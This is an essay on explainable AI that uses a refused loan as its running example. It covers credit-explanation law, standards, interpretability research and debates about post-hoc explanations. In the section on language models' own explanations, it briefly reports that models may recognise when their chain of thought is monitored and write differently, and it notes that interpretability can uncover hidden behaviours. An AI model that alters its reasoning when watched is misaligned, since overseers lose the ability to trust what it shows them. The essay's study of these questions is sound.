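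In practice, the applicant may have to wait longer, because the same amendment exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the main high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. If read literally, the exemption releases a lender with an existing credit model from both Article 13 and Article 86. A court might read it more narrowly, but an applicant refused credit in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

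### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before machine learning became common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing an applicant. The lender can include them in the refusal notice or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B expressly prohibits lenders from saying only that the applicant failed their internal standards or scored too low.

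Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, or use another method that gives substantially similar results.

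This same choice of comparison group changed the SHAP rankings. It makes no difference to the applicant in the two-input example, because any letter would list both the missed payment and the high debt. But if the model had hundreds of inputs and the letter had room for only four reasons, the comparison group could determine whether the letter mentioned the debt.

A lawful letter could name both problems without mentioning that fixing either would have been enough. It could also leave out the risk of 0.80 and the cut-off. Regulation B gives the applicant no right to a human review of the decision, although a separate law lets people dispute errors in their credit reports.

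The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used to say more about complex models. Circular 2022-03 warned that a lender could not excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". It added that post-hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders who use them must still be able to check their accuracy. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against picking the nearest reason on a sample form when it didn't accurately describe their actual reason.

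The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2025) withdrew many of its guidance documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one.

The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons, whatever model they use. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the notice of withdrawal contains no criticism of the content of any of the documents. The bureau withdrew them because it had adopted a policy of generally not issuing guidance. But the withdrawal removed the regulator's clearest statement that lenders need to check their explanation tools, and a careless lender might take that as permission not to check them.

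### What the refused applicant would receive

If a lender used a model bought from a vendor to refuse credit without human involvement, an applicant in Europe could use the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive together. An applicant in the United States would get a shorter list of reasons.

| Rule | Who owes the explanation | What the lender or vendor must provide | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
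| GDPR, Article 15 | Lender or credit agency, to the applicant | The applicant's data, and the procedure and principles actually applied to it | Since 2018, on request |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender, to the applicant | An explanation of the assessment, human intervention, a hearing for the applicant's view, and a review | Since 20 November 2026, on request |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Vendor, to the lender | A system whose output the lender can interpret, with instructions | From 2 December 2027 |
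| AI Act, Article 86 | Lender, to the applicant | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | Since 2 August 2026, but probably later for existing models |
| US Regulation B | Lender, to the applicant | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | Already in force |

None of these rules requires an inherently interpretable model, and a post-hoc tool could satisfy much of what they require. The lender can send the applicant the counterfactuals for the missed payment and the high debt. These are exactly true of the model, and they are the kind of information that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested might be enough. A SHAP ranking could supply the reasons for an American letter if the lender checks the ranking and can defend the comparison group used.

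Other uses of the tools are riskier. LIME's equal-weight figures for the applicant add up to 0.70, but the model predicted 0.80, so a lender that presented them as the model's logic would not be describing the principles "actually applied". A chart of Shapley values may be faithful but still not intelligible. In John-Mathews's experiment, such values barely helped people see what change would improve their chances, so a court might doubt that the values enable anyone to contest a decision.

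A readable model doesn't guarantee compliance either. If the lender sent the applicant its whole scorecard without comment, a court might find it inadequate, like the formula in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The lender would still have to explain which lines mattered and what they meant. A scorecard makes that easier, since the lender can read the reasons directly from it.

SmarterArticles argues that companies can meet all these duties and still leave people with a "hollow explanation". It cites a 2026 paper by three researchers in Germany who find that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. This limit is real, but the law doesn't rely on explanation alone to expose mistakes. The GDPR separately guarantees applicants a copy of their data, so the applicant can find the wrong debt record and demand a correction. Showing that the model treats a correct record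 unfairly is much harder, because it usually requires evidence about other people.

### NIST's principles and the ISO/IEC specification

Technical standards define explainability more directly than the laws do, but they are voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. For the refused loan, its principles would mean roughly the following:

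- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output, such as a ranking beside the 0.80.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand those reasons, so an applicant may need a different version from an engineer.
- Explanation accuracy: the reasons correctly reflect how the system produced the 0.80.
- Knowledge limits: the system works only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough, and so might decline to score an applicant unlike any past borrower.

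The first principle is easy to satisfy because it doesn't require the reasons to be correct or understandable. The next two add those requirements, which can conflict. A complete account of a large model could be accurate but mean nothing to the applicant. A single clear sentence could leave out the interaction between the two problems. The last principle goes beyond explanation and covers when anyone should use the system.

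NIST accepts both readable models and post-hoc explanations, so its principles fit the methods definition, with the added requirement that explanations be faithful. The principles do not include a right to appeal.

In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published technical specification 6254, which describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, including industry, policymakers and end users. It also gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives over a system's life. The two organisations' general AI vocabulary, standard 22989, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand.

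A buyer could use the ISO/IEC specification to choose a method for a given audience and NIST's principles to test the result. But a vendor's claim to conform to either document doesn't show that its customers' refusal letters are lawful, since neither specifies how many reasons a lender must give or who must hear a complaint.

### Whether policy should stop accepting post-hoc explanations

*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed official communications, reports, regulations and standards from the EU, the US and the UK, going back to 2018, and compared their common themes with research on explanation. It found that policies often relied on coarse notions of explanation and didn't properly consider whether organisations could produce useful explanations. This gives explanation providers a lot of discretion, which makes it easier for a company to look ethical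 without changing much. The paper recommends that policymakers pay more attention to definitions, feasibility and usability, and make explanation providers accountable.

The review's criticism is fair, but some of it is dated. The review came before the final AI Act and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which at least gave "meaningful information" a purpose and ruled out some bad answers. It also left out explanations that people give one another about business conduct, for example in an audit. That would exclude a lender's justification for its cut-off, so the review barely covers a central part of the governance definition.

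Witzel and colleagues argue that policymakers should write rules that distinguish between models that are interpretable from the start and explanations added afterwards, especially for high-risk decisions. All three work for a company that develops machine-learning technology, and their paper presents a new method for building explainable models, so they have a commercial interest in the distinction. But their argument doesn't depend on that interest, and it follows Rudin's case against relying on explanations of black boxes.

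Babic and Cohen (2023), two law professors, make a similar complaint in a *Minnesota Law Review* article. They call the usual explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design", because they supply reasons after the fact, and think they are often of very little value to policymakers. But they don't recommend interpretable models everywhere, and warn that these can involve real losses in performance, in medicine and elsewhere. O'Shaughnessy (2023), who uses US credit law as one of several case studies, finds that explanation techniques can be too complex, uncertain or restricted to meet the constraints lawmakers face.

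Some regulators are more willing to accept post-hoc explanations. OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, holds in *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does* that such techniques can explain the outcomes of hard-to-explain models. Participants in its industry forum agreed that the right level of explainability depends on many factors. A ban on post-hoc explanations would also rule out some useful ones. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* describes the complaint that counterfactuals only predict, after the decision, how it might have gone. This complaint is weak when the explanation comes from a lender, because the lender can run its own model on the changed case instead of predicting the result.

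The law should therefore judge an explanation more by its accuracy, which a regulator can test, than by when it was produced. The withdrawn American circular came close to this rule, since it allowed post-hoc methods but expected lenders to be able to check them. A regulator could apply the rule by taking a sample of refusal letters, changing the facts given as reasons in each, and rerunning the lender's model. If the predicted risks didn't change as the letters implied, the lender would have to fix its explanations or replace the model with one it could explain.

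## Language models and calls to redefine or replace the term, 2022 to 2026

None of the three definitions of explainable AI fits large language models well. These models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and people have used them for almost any task that involves writing since ChatGPT made them popular in late 2022. Testing an explanation is much harder with a language model than with a credit model, which turns a short list of facts into one number. A regulator can test a lender's refusal letter by changing the facts in it and rerunning the credit model.

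### A refusal in three paragraphs

Suppose the lender gives a language model the applicant's bank statements, a covering letter and the lending policy, and the model writes three paragraphs recommending a refusal.

Under the design definition, the lender should have used a model that people can follow, but nobody knows how to build one that can do everything the lender's model does. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that many modern models have no known interpretable form, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding them. Rudin, a co-author, said much the same in her August 2026 interview.

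The methods definition still applies, but it is less clear what a tool should explain. SHAP divides a number among the inputs, but here the output is three paragraphs. An engineer would first have to pick a number, such as the probability that the model writes "refuse", and then decide what it means to leave out one word of a bank statement. The result might be a ranking of several thousand words.

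The governance definition assumes that somebody knows which decision the system is making. But the company that trained a language model may not know that a lender uses it to decide on loans. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 observation by Anthropic researchers that people keep discovering new abilities and problems in large models years after training.

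The difficulty grows when several models work together as agents, calling software tools and one another in no fixed order. Afroogh and colleagues point out that explaining one model does not show how the whole system reached its result. They recommend tamper-resistant records of what each agent did. In the loan case, such a record could show that an agent had looked up the wrong person's debt, which would help the applicant more than any account of a model's internal workings.

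### Models' accounts of themselves

A language model can also write its own explanation. If the loan officer asks why it recommended a refusal, it writes a reason. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Those steps can affect the answer, because the model reads them as it continues writing, whereas a reason written after the recommendation can't affect it.

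When a user asked HOW, MYCIN displayed the rule it had run. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the recommendation. Afroogh and colleagues cite a finding by Turpin and others that chains of thought often fail to capture how a model reached its answer.

They also cite an experiment on checking news stories, in which GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts in 25% of its explanations. That is a poor result, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because GPT-4 may have accurately reported bad reasoning or given a sensible reason that played no part in its verdict. The result is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

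Fluent reasons can persuade people even when the reasons are wrong. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of hospital scans in which people took GPT-4's detailed rationales as a sign of competence and deferred to its recommendations, including bad ones. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that models can recognise that somebody is probably monitoring what they write. A monitor reading a model's chain of thought might therefore see different text from what the model would otherwise have produced.

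The lender can test some of these explanations. If the model writes that it would have recommended approval without the missed payment, an employee can delete the missed payment from the file and run the model again. This catches a false statement about what mattered, but it can easily miss an omission. If the applicant's surname also influenced the recommendation, the employee would have to think of changing the surname too. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that researchers use several incompatible notions of faithfulness for chains of thought, so a vendor that calls its model's explanations faithful should say which test the explanations passed.

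### Finding a neuron and switching it off

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the trained network rather than rely on the model's own explanations. They try to work out what the network's parts do and ideally test their conclusions by changing those parts.

Many of the parts are neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the text. As the model processes each piece of text, it keeps a running list of numbers, $h$, to which each layer adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron's contribution as its activation $a$, meaning how strongly it responds, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers $w$:

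$$h_{\text{after}}=h_{\text{before}}+a\,w$$

Imagine that the lender's language model gives the same four risks as the loan table, and that its engineers want to know how it handles missed payments. They could proceed like this:

1. They run thousands of documents through the model and collect the passages that activate one neuron most strongly. Nearly all the passages mention late or missed payments, so they label it "missed payment".
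2. They run the applicant's file again with that neuron's activation set to zero. If the model takes account of the missed payment only through this neuron, the risk should fall from 0.80 to 0.30, the figure for high debt alone.
3. They switch the neuron on for somebody who has high debt but no missed payment. The risk should rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

If the risk stays at 0.80 in the second step, the label may still describe what activates the neuron, but the model doesn't depend on that neuron for this answer, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. A fall to 0.30 would be much better evidence than the label alone, because it would show that the neuron affects the result. This test also differs from an ordinary counterfactual explanation, which changes the applicant's file but not the model.

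Real neurons are rarely this tidy, but the approach has practical uses. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in openly available models based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Changing these neurons steered the models' behaviour about as well as methods that need training. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. A trained classifier may still be the better choice for a lender that only wants to detect one kind of text.

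### Tool, transparency or community

Mechanistic interpretability starts with a finished network, so it is post-hoc in timing, and Moshkovitz and colleagues list it among XAI methods. Afroogh and colleagues keep it separate from XAI. In their glossary, a model's transparency can be "immediate or achieved", so a network could become interpretable if researchers worked out how it operates.

Such a network would not meet the strict design definition, because its builders didn't design it to be understood. It would still have the main advantage Rudin wants, because the explanation would describe the actual computation. But a complete description of a large network could be as unreadable as its original numbers, and researchers would need to simplify it without making it false.

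Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that describes a network's internals
- any research by the community that calls itself mechanistic
- any research on interpreting AI, especially language models

In the loan case, labelling the neuron would satisfy the second meaning, but only the tests that change its activation would satisfy the first. Some researchers are stricter and require a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the difference with induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", these heads locate the "B" that followed an earlier "A" and help the model predict another "B". Describing the heads explains an important step, but not how the model recognises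 that the text repeats or how it turns their output into its final prediction.

The third meaning depends on who did the research. Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020, when he was studying image networks at OpenAI, to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which researchers had begun to distrust. Language researchers had been examining neural networks since at least 2016 and had held a workshop on the subject since 2018. When Olah's former OpenAI colleagues turned to language models in 2021, a second community formed around their work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it often reinvented methods that the language researchers already had.

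Saphra and Wiegreffe published their history at the older community's workshop, so they are not neutral observers. But they give many examples of the overlap, and the division was never complete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from universities as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research.

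Mechanistic interpretability is a post-hoc approach that aims at transparency, and the name also refers to a community. The approach and its aim matter more to a buyer than the community does. A vendor could use the name after only looking at a model's activations, so the buyer should ask what happened when the vendor changed them.

### The October 2026 dispute over readable neurons

The missed-payment neuron example assumes that a neuron has one recognisable function. For years many researchers doubted this because they kept finding neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things. The best-known, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

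The leading explanation for why a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents several concepts with the same ones. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. The second model only approximates the first, which raises the old problem of whether an explanation is faithful to the model it explains.

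In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the evidence for superposition had misled the field, including him. Cammarata, who now works at the start-up Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence at OpenAI. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share.

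Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the early image network that provided much of the original evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he made ordinary improvements to the network's design without changing its size or training data.

His evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

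Cammarata thinks that what looks like a neuron's second job is often an extension of its first. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This progression makes sense to someone who watched the neuron develop during training but could easily look random to anyone else. He calls his conclusions a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it.

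Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people can so far explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

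Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons to which a person can give a sensible short label, which resembles Lipton's idea of decomposability. Hilton's figure concerns how much of the whole process researchers can explain. A lender could have a good label for every neuron in its model and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce one loan refusal. Cammarata accepts that the importance of such combinations is an open question.

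Other research supports parts of his case. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons represent its computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, meaning that comparably few units matter at once. They used neurons to trace causal paths through a model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in November that neurons are sparse, that people can describe them concisely and that their activity is predictable.

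Tigges and colleagues switched off all but the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for the same result. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each piece of text rose about twentyfold, which makes larger models harder to follow.

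Even 320 neurons per layer is far more than the seven or so items that Rudin thinks people can hold in mind. Cammarata has given good reasons to study neurons directly, and software can probably help people search through them. Nanda's criticism still seems right about the word "readable", since a loan officer could not read such a model. testingthewaters adds that outsiders can't tell whether the findings apply to companies' unpublished models.

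### What researchers publish and practitioners use

Researchers in the rest of the field disagree over words in much the same way. In *XAI is in trouble*, Weber, Johs and colleagues (2024) identify four problems: researchers disagree about what XAI covers, lack precise definitions that others adopt, give weak motivations for their work, and evaluate it inconsistently. Weber and colleagues attribute these problems to the difficulty of borrowing from other disciplines and to a lack of scientific rigour.

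Moshkovitz and colleagues provide figures for some of these complaints. They selected 617 papers about explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. A "yes" on faithfulness therefore doesn't mean that the paper tested it well.

| What the papers claimed to do | Share of papers |
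|---|---|
| Propose a new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Formally define interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| Include a study with human users | 11% |

If these figures are roughly right, researchers produced new explanation methods much faster than they defined what those methods should achieve or tested whether the methods helped anyone. Research topics had also changed since LIME and SHAP. About 31% of papers dealt with concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, and 19% with mechanistic interpretability, compared with 18% for feature attribution and saliency maps.

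To check Gemini's accuracy, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 of the more than 12,000 questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). A sample this small is compatible with a true agreement rate between about 70% and 96%. Errors matter most for the low figures. If Gemini wrongly reported a user study in one paper out of ten, the survey would show user studies in about 10% of papers even if nobody had run one. The 77% figure for new methods is more reliable, because errors of that size would still leave a large majority.

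The survey's scope is also somewhat unclear. Moshkovitz and colleagues define XAI as post-hoc explanation, but Gemini classified half the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanation of black boxes. The search had included the word "interpretable" to avoid missing relevant work. The papers supposedly date from 2023 and 2024, but the detailed results include a 2025 conference. The survey includes no conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

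Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods. Of the 34 whose answers they analysed, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, 58.8% wanted to increase trust, and 52.9% wanted to debug or improve a model. Only three people (8.8%) named compliance with regulations as a goal.

Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked in universities and only six in industry, so this result doesn't show that the law has little influence on companies. A survey of bank compliance departments would probably give very different results. Moshkovitz and colleagues left another nine respondents out of the main results because those nine used only inherently interpretable models. The exclusion follows from their definition of XAI and makes little difference to the compliance figure, which would be four out of 43 with them included.

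The answers about everyday practice are more worrying. Over half of respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. About 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet 76.5% thought the methods had helped moderately or significantly. People who liked the tools may have been more willing to answer, and users can be enthusiastic about a tool they misread, as Kaur and colleagues found with data scientists.

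### Splitting, tightening or renaming the field

Biecek and Samek propose a division between human values and model validation, which would stop a vendor from presenting a debugging tool as a benefit to applicants. The division works less well for the refusal, because an applicant who disputes the debt record is also checking whether the system worked. Applicants and the people validating the model would both need accurate explanations of the same decision.

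Stefan Haufe, who also contributed to Afroogh and colleagues' paper, wants researchers to define formally what makes an explanation correct. Suppose the lender's records combine long-term debt, which predicts default, with holiday borrowing, which doesn't. If a second input gives the holiday borrowing alone, a good model will subtract it:

$$\text{long-term debt}=\text{recorded debt}-\text{holiday borrowing}$$

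For somebody with £6,000 of recorded debt and £2,000 of holiday borrowing, the model would subtract the holiday borrowing and use £4,000. A feature attribution can give holiday borrowing a large share of the prediction, even though that borrowing has no statistical relationship with default. Afroogh and colleagues discuss a similar case involving age and call such inputs suppressor variables.

The attribution correctly answers the question of what the model uses, but it misleads a reader who takes it as an answer to who defaults. A formal definition would be an improvement because the researcher would have to choose which of these questions to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend something similar and praise counterfactual explanations for having a precise aim. But SHAP already has a formal definition and a proof, and it still gives the refused applicant different rankings in two populations.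 A proof can establish that a method answers a stated question, but that question still has to come from the lender, the applicant or the law.

Another approach treats explanation as causal knowledge, or knowledge of what an intervention would change. Afroogh and colleagues regard attributions without causal evidence as hints for further research at best. This standard is practical for claims about the model, because engineers can change an input or switch off a neuron and see what happens. Claims about the world are much harder to support. The model's predicted risk falls to 0.20 when the debt is removed from the file, but paying off the debt might not make this person more likely to repay a loan. A refusal letter needs to be accurate about the model, while a lender that gives financial advice would also need evidence about the world.

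Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and others who work on human-centred XAI study the people and organisations around a model as well as the model itself. Ehsan and his colleagues describe a "sociotechnical gap" between what a system can support technically and what people need from it. In one of their cases, cited by Afroogh and colleagues, a system called Kuro was 90% accurate but reached only 10% user engagement. Accuracy was not enough for Kuro, though one case can't show how common such failures are. The approach suits the governance definition and would help the lender notice that applicants have nowhere to send a complaint. It still has to be combined with technical tests, because it can't determine whether a language model's stated reason is true.

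Giving each aim its own word might also help. In pathology, for example, a developer may call a heat map an explanation, while a pathologist expects the diagnostic criteria for classifying tissue. Separate names would make this mismatch easier to see. But "mechanistic interpretability" began as a separate name for this reason and had acquired four meanings by 2024. New words are likely to help only where a contract, standard or journal also specifies what someone must do to use them.

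### Replacing explanation with verification

Afroogh and colleagues go furthest and recommend abandoning post-hoc XAI as a way to win users' trust. Their main replacement is "interactive AI", in which qualified experts take part in development, test the system's outputs and certify it for particular uses. Other people would rely on these experts as patients rely on their doctors.

Afroogh and colleagues base part of their case on a logical argument about proxy models, the simpler models that some tools use to imitate a black box. Like Rudin, they hold that a perfect proxy would make the black box unnecessary. They add that an imperfect proxy needs a third model to explain how the two relate, then perhaps a fourth to explain the third, and so on without end.

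The endless sequence doesn't follow, because an incomplete explanation can still be enough for its purpose. A counterfactual leaves out nearly everything about the model, but nobody needs another model to understand it. The argument also doesn't apply to it because it involves no proxy.

The argument depends almost entirely on Afroogh and colleagues' narrow definition of XAI, which leaves out readable models. They also judge XAI mainly by whether it earns users' trust, an aim they attribute to DARPA. In the broader usage, a readable scorecard counts as XAI, so the problem doesn't arise.

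The definition also makes the recommendation sound more drastic than it is. Afroogh and colleagues would keep LIME, SHAP, mechanistic interpretability and even decision trees for developers to debug or improve models, but would call them "model-centred interpretability". In practice, they object to presenting the output of such tools to users as the reason for a decision.

Afroogh and colleagues' evidence for that objection doesn't depend on the definition. In a study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI system with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias. The explanations failed as a safeguard, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show that they caused harm, because it reflects the biased advice and the explanations together. Afroogh and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted empty explanations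 about as much as real ones.

Verification works best where somebody can check the output soon and with reasonable effort, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof. For loan refusals, verification, like the accuracy tests that London favours, can't find an error in one person's file or show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The law would still require the lender to give reasons.

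Tests of outputs can also miss how a system gets its results. Afroogh and colleagues describe models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow instead of signs of the disease. Such a model might perform well until it was used in a hospital with different routines. Experts could discover the problem by testing the model there, or sooner by examining what it relied on. Testing outputs and examining how a system works support each other, which is a reason to keep both.

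Afroogh and colleagues recognise some risks in their proposal. Expert reviewers may share biases, slow deployment or act as gatekeepers for powerful interests, and some people may have no access to an expert. An applicant who didn't trust the lender would have little reason to trust a panel the lender chose.

They also hold that a perfectly accurate system would need no explanation in practice. That is plausible for software that reads a postcode, but even a perfectly accurate risk estimate wouldn't justify the lender's choice of cut-off.
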